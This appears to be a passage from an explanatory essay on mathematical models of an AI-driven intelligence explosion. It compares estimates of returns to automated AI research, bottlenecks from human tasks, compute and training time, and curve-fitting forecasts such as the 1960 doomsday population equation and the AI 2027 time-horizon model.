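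Most of these data also measure how efficiently an AI system can be trained, whereas the substitution L = C × A needs a measure of how much research the trained system can do. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the mismatch but think it makes an explosion more likely, because a developer who trains models more efficiently can also train better ones. In the online discussion, one participant concluded from a comment by Davidson that useful labour might rise roughly as the square of algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency would then quadruple the labour, and the effective returns would double from 1.5 to 3. This assumption affects the result more than most of the statistical choices do, and there is little direct evidence for it.

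### The dispute over precision

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), go on to ask how far such an explosion would get. They need four estimates:

- how much progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research;
- the value of r;
- how quickly extra researchers working in parallel become less useful;
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

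The model draws each value at random from a range, calculates the resulting curve, and repeats this many times. According to Forethought's announcement of the paper, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they will compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from software and computing power combined.

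Davidson and Houlden write that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on Epoch's 2024 estimates. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence about r, and an error in those estimates would affect both.

One critic objected that the model was far more detailed than knowledge of its inputs justified. The main example was the room for improvement. The paper put the highest possible learning efficiency at ten thousand to ten billion times that of the human brain, based partly on guesses such as a gain of 3 to 30 times from fundamentally better learning algorithms. The critic asked why that gain couldn't be 300 times or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. Many of the inputs for the initial speedup were also guesses, made by five employees of AI companies. A 40-page paper with a simulation might lead readers to think the forecast rested on much more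 evidence than it did.

Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and the paper is long because he and Houlden tried to estimate each input in several ways. In his view, drawing inputs at random shows what a wide range of guesses implies without adding detail. He largely conceded the point about limits: he called that estimate especially ungrounded, said the range should have been wider, and added warnings to the paper. He still thought the paper contained some evidence about the size of an explosion, including evidence that r may already be below 1, in which case an explosion wouldn't last long.

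Both of them have a point, but a bad estimate of the limits affects some results much more than others. The earlier example, in which efficiency starts out doubling every month, shows this if we assume for simplicity that the limits have no effect until software reaches them. With r = 0.7, a ten-thousandfold improvement takes about 12 years and a ten-billionfold improvement takes over 4,000, so it hardly matters which limit is correct. With r = 3, software reaches the lower limit within 82 days and the higher one about four hours later, so the limit affects the size of the explosion but hardly its date.

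The paper's 60% estimate is therefore more reliable than its 20% estimate. Davidson equates ten years of progress with an efficiency gain of about ten billion times, so three years would be a gain of roughly a thousand times. That is below even the lower limit, so the 60% estimate depends mainly on r and the initial speedup, while the 20% estimate also depends on the guess about limits.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

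Estimates of r concern what would happen after AI takes over all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself, while people still do much of the work. Progress would accelerate by itself, in their sense, if the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency kept rising even with a constant number of human researchers and a constant amount of computing power. This is equivalent to p being above 1 at the present level of A.

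They write the condition as a product:

r × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from more efficient algorithms) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If AI does all the research and L = C × A, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1%. The last two factors then multiply to 1, and the condition reduces to r > 1.

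| Factor | Data it needs | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| r | growth of algorithmic efficiency and of each research input, weighted by its share of spending | efficiency grows by 1.5 to 10 times a year, staff by 2 to 3 times and the supply of chips by 3.3 times; no figures for spending on AI researchers |
| Research effort from better AI | studies of how much a more capable model speeds up whole research projects | almost nothing beyond surveys in which technical staff estimate their own gains |
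| Better AI from more efficient algorithms | capability scores for models trained with different amounts of computing power | fairly good data |

For r, Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research input to be tripling each year, so r = 1. For the last factor they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. A doubling of training compute has been associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise the score by the same amount.

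These two figures imply a threshold for the missing one. When r = 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort. If a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points of capability, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would be at the threshold.

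Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

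The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because it depends on r being 1. The next table gives the product for other growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, all from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Growth in research input stays at threefold a year. The twofold productivity gain is the top of the range in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

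| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Product if AI doubles productivity | Product if AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The tenfold estimate includes every kind of algorithmic improvement, while the threefold one covers only the first stage of training. If the tenfold estimate and the engineers' estimate are both right, the feedback has already passed the threshold. Both could easily be too high. Research input may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the product further. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had risen a hundredfold in six months.

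An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent increase. Suppose AI made no difference to productivity during the first 8 points and quadrupled it during the last 8. The gain per point would be 17% over the last 8, above the threshold, but the average over all 16 would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's models from 2025.

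An experiment by METR provides evidence on the other side. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while spending on human experts continued to produce gains. If this is typical, running more AI researchers is worth much less than L = C × A implies.

Even if the product is above 1 now, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of the work than at others, which could lead to short spurts of growth. For example, if two steps in training each account for half the cost and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can never fall by more than half, however fast that step improves. They also think it plausible that AI will improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but more slowly at other economically useful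 work. However, income from better AI pays for more chips and data, and this extra feedback could push the total feedback above 1 even if software research alone is below 1.

This result is consistent with Eth and Davidson's conclusion that r is probably above 1. At 9% per point, doubling efficiency now increases research effort by about 48%, whereas Eth and Davidson assume it would increase effort by 100% under full automation. The feedback could therefore be too weak today but become strong enough when AI can do the rest of the work.

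### How precisely p has to be known

The formula for the blow-up date makes it easy to check how much an error in these estimates would matter. The table shows the results for five values of p, assuming software efficiency starts out doubling once a year.

| p | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years | Time to a thousandfold gain | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | 20 times | 88 years | never |
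| 0.95 | 24 times | 380 times | 11.9 years | never |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,020 times | 10.0 years | never |
| 1.05 | 45 times | 5,000 times | 8.4 years | 29 years |
| 1.5 | – | – | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |

The middle three rows, on either side of the knife edge, reach a thousandfold gain within three and a half years of one another, so preparing for any one of these futures would involve much the same work. By year 20, however, the gain is about 37,000 times with p = 0.95 and 18 billion times with p = 1.05.

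Early data could hardly distinguish p = 1.05 from p = 0.95. With p = 1.05, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. After three doublings, the doubling time has fallen from 12 months to 10.8, while with p = 0.95 it has risen to 13.3. Epoch's estimate of the doubling time for language models' training efficiency is 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which is too wide to reveal a change of one month.

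Larger differences in p greatly change the timing. Epoch's range for image recognition, from r = 0.8 to r = 2.4, corresponds to values of p from 0.75 to 1.58 if λ = 1. A thousandfold gain takes 27 years at the low end of this range, 4.3 years at the central estimate of r = 1.4, and 2.4 years at the high end. Narrowing the range would be very useful, even if it still didn't show whether p is above or below 1.

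The estimates in these models affect the forecast in different ways.

| Estimate | What a change in it can do |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency relative to research input (r) | change the class of curve |
| How much research effort increases when algorithms improve | change the class of curve |
| λ, if r is already known | move the dates |
| Amount of computing power, if it stays fixed | move the dates |
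| Speed of progress when AI takes over | move the dates |
| Distance to the limits of software | change how far the growth goes |

For example, if r = 1.4 and efficiency initially doubles once a year, the blow-up comes after 5 years with λ = 1 and 10 years with λ = 0.5. With r fixed, the blow-up happens for any positive λ, because β must change in proportion to λ.

As in Roth's model, the starting speed can matter more than the class of curve. If r = 0.8 and efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over, a thousandfold gain takes 2.2 years. That is about half the time it takes if r = 1.4 but efficiency is initially doubling once a year.

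## Research that still needs people or more computing power

The estimates of r in the last section describe what would happen once AI does all the research. Until then, people do part of it, and even afterwards the AI needs computers to run its experiments. Both limits could slow the feedback or stop it from accelerating.

### The last human tasks

A commenter under Roth's post suggested a very simple way to include the people. Suppose people must do a share q of the research, and machines do the rest s times as fast as people would. A year's worth of research then takes q years of human work and (1 − q)/s years of machine work, so research speeds up by a factor of

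1/(q + (1 − q)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl used in the 1960s to argue that extra processors do little to speed up a program if part of it has to run in sequence.

| Human share q | Speed-up if s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

While people still do a tenth of the work, replacing machines that are 100 times as fast as people with machines that are 1,000 times as fast speeds up research only slightly. Automating the last hundredth of the work speeds it up far more. If machines are 100 times as fast as people (s = 100) and the share of the work people do (q) falls from 100% by one percentage point a month, research is nine times as fast after 90 months, 50 times as fast after 99 months, and 100 times as fast after 100 months.

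The commenter thought this looked like a hard takeoff. The argument requires q to still be falling at a reasonable rate when it reaches zero. The commenter considered this the normal case, because only a coincidence would make q flatten out just as it got there. The commenter also claimed that the argument doesn't depend on how difficult AI research is, which is what the whole dispute between Roth and his critics is about.

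That claim is only partly right. The sudden rise in the last month does not depend on the returns to research, though it does depend on s (with s = 10, the speed-up goes only from 9.2 to 10). What happens afterwards depends almost entirely on the returns. Suppose software efficiency was doubling once a year and research suddenly becomes 100 times as fast, so that the next doubling takes under four days. With λ = 1 and r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and efficiency reaches infinity in 12 days. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Efficiency then doubles seven times in 15 months, but the eighth doubling takes more than a year, so progress is slower than it was before machines took over the research.

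The difficulty of research also affects how q falls. People lose their share of the work because AI improves, and AI improves faster as research speeds up. If each percentage-point drop in q takes a month of research at the human pace, and the speed-up applies to that research too, the human share takes 50 months to fall to 10%, another 18 days to fall to 1%, and 11 hours to disappear. This is far more abrupt than the commenter's version.

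It also assumes that the last task is no harder to automate than the first. The commenter expected Hanson to object that the last 10% of a job often takes 90% of the work. The right-hand column below follows that rule by making the research needed to bring the human share down to q proportional to 1/q, scaled so that both columns agree in the first row. Machines are again 100 times as fast as people.

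| Fall in the human share | Every point takes the same research | The last tasks take most of the research |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to 10% | 50 months | 50 months |
| 10% to 1% | 18 days | 5.6 years |
| 1% to 0.1% | 10 hours | 20 years |

In the right-hand column, research is nine times as fast after four years and 50 times as fast after about ten, and the human share never reaches zero. That is not a hard takeoff in the commenter's sense, although a ninefold speedup would still be dramatic. The commenter granted that this kind of decline in the human share supports Christiano's expectation that the world will be very strange well before the last human task disappears. So the abruptness of takeoff depends on how much research it takes to automate each remaining task, which Amdahl's law does not determine.

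AI's help before full automation can shorten takeoff considerably. In Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, going from 20% to full automation would take about 12 years with his best-guess inputs and no help from AI. Counting partial automation of research and the wider economy reduces this to about 5 years.

### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out what happens if people never drop out completely. He keeps Jones's law for how research improves the technology level A, but in place of a number of researchers he puts the output of many different research tasks. People can do all of the tasks. AI can do a share of them, and the share left to people is

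q = A^(−μ)

which shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. A larger μ means that better technology takes tasks over faster.

The models in the last section count all researchers in the same units, so enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so in his model an AI that can't do a task contributes nothing to it, however many copies are running.

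In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets from a unit of computing power on those tasks. Efficiency grows as A^η. The number of human researchers and the stock of computers stay fixed.

The tasks are complements, so extra work on one doesn't fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution σ (unrelated to Burtsev's σ) measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. At σ = 0, research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law. At values closer to 1, extra work on some tasks partly compensates for too little work on others. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy.

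The next table uses his formula with σ = 0.61 to show total research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

| AI labour, compared with the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| 100,000 times | 5.9 | 354 | 39,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, research output never reaches six times the human level, because people still have to do the other half. In general, it can't exceed q^(−1/(1−σ)) times the human level. With σ = 0 this limit is 1/q, which is Amdahl's law with infinitely fast machines. If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, research output approaches this limit while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the remaining tasks account for more and more of the cost as others become very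 cheap.

If AI's capability improves but its efficiency doesn't, the same amount of AI labour has to be spread over more tasks. In the top row, AI supplies ten times as much labour as the staff, so the total is eleven times what the staff supply. Research output therefore can't exceed eleven times what the staff would produce alone, even if AI learns to do 99.9% of the tasks. As ideas get harder to find, a fixed workforce can't maintain its rate of progress, whether it consists of people or machines.

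Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

- efficiency returns, λη/β, are above 1;
- capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), are above 1.

Efficiency returns are the r of the last section, measured by the cost of running AI instead of the cost of training it. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by the human tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines the growth exponent, p = 1 + β × (smaller return − 1). If both are above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, even though people still have tasks to do at every moment before it. A vertical asymptote therefore doesn't require full automation, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. The size of the human staff and the number of computers affect only the date.

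### How time horizons enter the calibration

Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates. For efficiency, he divides the natural logarithm of yearly growth in AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by that of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). This gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is close to the knife-edge value of 1.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model completes tasks of that length half the time. On METR's tasks, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so its natural logarithm has grown by 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and 54% to larger training runs, which he leaves out because his model holds computing power fixed.

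To work out what share of tasks a longer horizon lets AI do, he needs to know how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. For long tasks, he assumes that the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k), and he estimates k = 1.31 from METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then removes 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the work that only people could do. So software progress shrinks the human share at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16 a year. Dividing this by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives the capability returns of 3.45, apart from rounding.

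He then draws all six inputs at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence, 200,000 times.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Acceleration never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest. A more exact growth rate for the time horizon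 would remove almost none of the uncertainty. The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate makes no difference, because both horizons have grown at the same rate.

The baseline of 3.45 is well above 1, but little evidence supports it. The estimate of k comes from the 15 METR tasks that take people more than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, k falls to 0.52 and capability returns fall to 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that tasks can't compensate for each other at all, has about the same effect. Doing both brings capability returns down to 0.5. METR also chose tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, so k reflects the design of METR's test more than the work AI researchers do. Tadepalli compares k with estimates from two other sets of tasks, 1.34 and 1.87, but neither set consists of AI research.

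Anthropic's ratings of its own research allow a rough check. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite them in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If everything else counts as human work, the human share shrank at a rate of 0.70 a year, compared with the 2.5 a year that Tadepalli's method implies before he removes the effect of larger training runs. Putting 0.70 into his formula gives capability returns of just under 1. Five months of one company's ratings can't settle the matter, and they leave out tasks that AI could do but people still supervise closely. Even so, the capability condition looks less secure than the 85% suggests.

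Another weakness is that the efficiency estimate depends on how its sources are weighted. Tadepalli averages four sources, giving half the weight to falling prices for running open models, which alone imply efficiency returns of 1.36. The source that pulls the average down found that AI training became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. That factor alone gives returns of 0.1. Without this source, the baseline would be 1.26 instead of 1.07. But it may be the most relevant of the four, because the model is meant to show what would happen if computing power stopped growing, and gains that depend on scale would then be harder to repeat.

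Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is the likely bottleneck. In his model this is true in the long run, but not necessarily at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) a day. An AI uses around 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work, so expert-level AI that needed as much computing power as present systems would amount to some 20 million researchers, or 10,000 times the research staff of a company with 2,000 human researchers. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, Tadepalli's formula puts research at 315 times the human level. Making the AI ten times as efficient raises that figure to only 354, while extending it to 95% of the tasks raises it to about 1,360. Efficiency becomes the tighter limit only once AI can do roughly 97% of the tasks.

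This matters for his advice to governments. He suggests that a policymaker who wants to prevent an explosion should cap efficiency progress, since lowering efficiency returns by about 6% from the baseline would bring them down to 1. This removes the asymptote in the model, but growth exactly at the threshold is still exponential, and a company with plenty of AI labour could greatly speed up research under such a cap by automating more tasks.

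### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Tadepalli's model uses computing power only to run the AI researchers. Those researchers would also need computing power to train test models and compare methods, and he names this as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks he leaves out. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats it as one of the strongest objections to acceleration without new hardware.

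The objection is convincing only if researchers can't get by with fewer experiments. Extra researchers might design experiments more carefully or test ideas on small models first. Or they might find that useful ideas can be recognized only in large, expensive runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as an elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers, and derive what it implies when AI can do everything human researchers do and compute is fixed.

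| Elasticity between compute and researchers | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 (substitutes) | r above 1, as in the last section |
| exactly 1 | r above 1/(1 − compute's share of the research input) |
| below 1 (complements) | ideas get easier to find as technology advances |

For example, with an elasticity of 1 and a compute share of 40%, r has to exceed 1.67. The condition in the bottom row nearly rules out an explosion. Once researchers vastly outnumber the experiments they can run, adding researchers achieves almost nothing, so progress accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, a constant human staff could have caused an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

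Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The two are substitutes if companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, and complements if they kept the proportions about the same. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, up to 2024, Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes and an explosion possible.

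But these companies' models have also grown enormously, and an experiment that was informative for a small model may reveal little about a large one. So Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models as the input instead. The elasticity was then −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

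An example with invented numbers shows how one history can give both answers. Pay doubles, the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth, and a company ends up using 200 times as much research compute per researcher. Compute is then 20 times cheaper relative to pay, so the elasticity is ln 200/ln 20, or 1.8. Over the same period, the company's largest training runs grow 250-fold. An experiment the size of the largest run now costs 12.5 times as much relative to pay as it used to, yet the company runs only 20% fewer of them per researcher. Measured in these experiments, the elasticity is ln 1.25/ln 12.5, or 0.09. The company kept buying them even though they had become far more expensive, which suggests that it couldn't do without them.

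Each estimate has a serious problem. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, but it changes it completely. The estimate based on experiments uses almost no data about them. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, and they used it to set research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year. The number of large experiments each company could run is therefore constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Whether the model predicts an explosion therefore depends on a quantity that AI companies know and outsiders have had to guess.

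More efficient algorithms don't automatically solve the problem. They reduce the computing power an experiment needs, but they also let a company get more from its largest training run, so a test still needs the same share of the computing power used by the run it is meant to inform. Learning from smaller experiments helps more. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed improvement of this kind only raises the limit on research output. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones for as long as the explosion lasted.

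### Data and training time

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that an explosion without new hardware looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research could improve these extrapolations.

They also calculate how fast progress would be if neither compute nor data were a limit. Averaging estimates for three areas of AI research, they take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4, and they assume that training efficiency initially doubles every four and a half months. Progress would then become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. This λ is odd, because duplicated work should keep it at 1 or below. With the same r and λ = 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, so progress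 would still accelerate, though a bottleneck in compute or data could change that conclusion.

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already work around this by having a model make many attempts and learn from the correct ones. AI research has a similar advantage, since an AI can change a training method and measure the result fairly quickly. Biology may not, because answers there often require slow and expensive laboratory work. AI research could therefore keep accelerating during a data shortage while AI abilities in other fields lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would ease the shortage.

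Training time also limits how much AI can speed up progress. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and Amdahl's law applies to them just as it does to human work. Suppose a new model takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research 100 times as fast, it takes less than three days, but training still takes three months, so the whole cycle is about four times as fast. To do better, a company would have to shorten the training run or keep improving the same model after its main training. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but have no direct evidence of how far either could go.

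## Curves fitted to data: world population and AI task length

A forecaster can avoid estimating these bottlenecks by fitting a curve to past data and extending it. The data already reflect whatever has slowed growth so far, but not whatever might slow it later, so the extended curve can be badly wrong. For example, a hyperbola fitted world population for nearly two thousand years and then failed within a few decades. A well-known 2025 AI forecast used a curve of the same family.

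### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because the animals compete for food. The three researchers suspected that people were different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the population N, which gives the feedback law with p above 1. The solution is a hyperbola:

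N = K/(t* − t)^k, where k = 1/(p − 1)

To find the three constants, they used 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. The best fit, with t as the calendar year, was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power of 0.99 corresponds to p = 2.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The date in the title falls 87% of the way through 2026. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, and the fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years.

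| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| early October 2026 | 1,700 billion | 8.3 billion |

For decades the formula seemed, if anything, to predict too small a population. A 1987 follow-up in *Science*, listed on Stuart Umpleby's website, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000.

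The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. Under the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have passed 2% in 1977 and reached 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, was already below the formula's rate by the late 1970s, and had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000. The total stayed above the formula's for another two decades only because population had grown faster than the formula predicted around 1960. Anyone checking only the total would have kept confirming the prediction for about twenty years after it started to fail.

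Growth slowed because the world average number of children per woman fell from about five in 1960 to a little over two today. The 1960 paper had proposed something similar, deliberate control of the birth rate with families of just over two children. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to the problem of population growth. He didn't expect the population to become infinite.

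### What the population fit had established

The fit was good evidence that percentage growth had risen along with population for two thousand years, which rules out a single exponential for the whole period. It couldn't show that growth would keep rising at population levels nobody had yet seen. The margin of 5.5 years has the same weakness, because it allows for errors in the old estimates but takes the law itself for granted. (Extended backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as the three researchers cheerfully pointed out.)

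The population record also doesn't single out one blow-up date. *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonably good fit with k = 1.17, in which population becomes infinite near 2100. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a ceiling to the same law and finds a fit that also looks good, in which population never becomes infinite.

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* summarises his work, he found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population over the last million years, and he derived hyperbolic growth from a pair of linked processes. For most of history, the food supply limited how many people could live, so better technology led to more people instead of richer people. In the simplest version, population rises in proportion to technology. More people also have more ideas, and everyone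 can use a good idea once somebody has had it. If each person is equally likely to have one, the percentage growth of technology is proportional to population. Combining the two gives

dN/dt = constant × N²

which is the law that von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted.

Kremer's account also helps explain the failure, because smaller families weakened the link from better technology to a larger population. A curve fitted only to total population can't show that the trend depends on this link, so the curve alone can't predict such a change.

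In the models of software research, the corresponding link is that more efficient software leads to more AI research. The limits on experiments and training time could weaken that link.

### Doubling times that shrink by a tenth

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a year in which AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing people. One of its appendices forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the appendix's two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the measure Tadepalli used to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks.

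The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. They gave a weight of 40 to 45% to an exponential and the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Their central estimate for the present doubling time was 4.5 months, but 4 makes the arithmetic simpler. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

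This is the same kind of sum as Solomonoff's shrinking intervals. Today's horizon doesn't appear in it. If H₀ is the horizon now and t is in months, the curve is

H = H₀/(1 − t/40)^6.58

The power is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9, and the growth exponent is p = 1.15. The table shows two histories that differ only in their starting point. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Months from now | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 nanoseconds |
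|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 hours | 1.4 microseconds |
| 30 | just over 1 working year | 0.14 milliseconds |
| 36 | 470 working years | 0.06 seconds |
| 39 | 4.3 million working years | 9 minutes |
| 39.9 | 16 trillion working years | 270 working years |
| 40 | infinite | infinite |

In the right-hand column, AI is still unable to do a ten-minute task a month before it can do tasks of any length.

The time horizon required for a superhuman coder also has little effect on the date this curve predicts. Forecaster Eli Lifland set the requirement at 10 years, while his colleague Nikola set it at a month and a half. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the superexponential curve reaches Nikola's figure after 29 months and Lifland's after 37. An exponential with the same doubling time reaches them more than two years apart.

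### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, derived this equation from the forecasters' verbal description and pointed out its odd behaviour. A Reddit user had already run the whole simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs without a superexponential curve gave much later dates.

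Any forecast from a power law with p above 1 shares this oddity, because the blow-up date depends only on p and the present growth rate, as the formula from Roth's model showed.

The forecasters replied in December 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed with the mathematics but thought the nanosecond test changed the wrong thing. In their view, the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so an AI with a much lower horizon would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. One should therefore shift the whole curve to the right.

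In the example, the shift increases the time until the horizon becomes infinite from 40 months to 145 years. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, so for the doubling time to be 4 months at 15 minutes, it has to be over 14 years at 15 nanoseconds. This answers the objection as a matter of logic, but the original program didn't make the shift and kept the doubling time fixed whatever the horizon.

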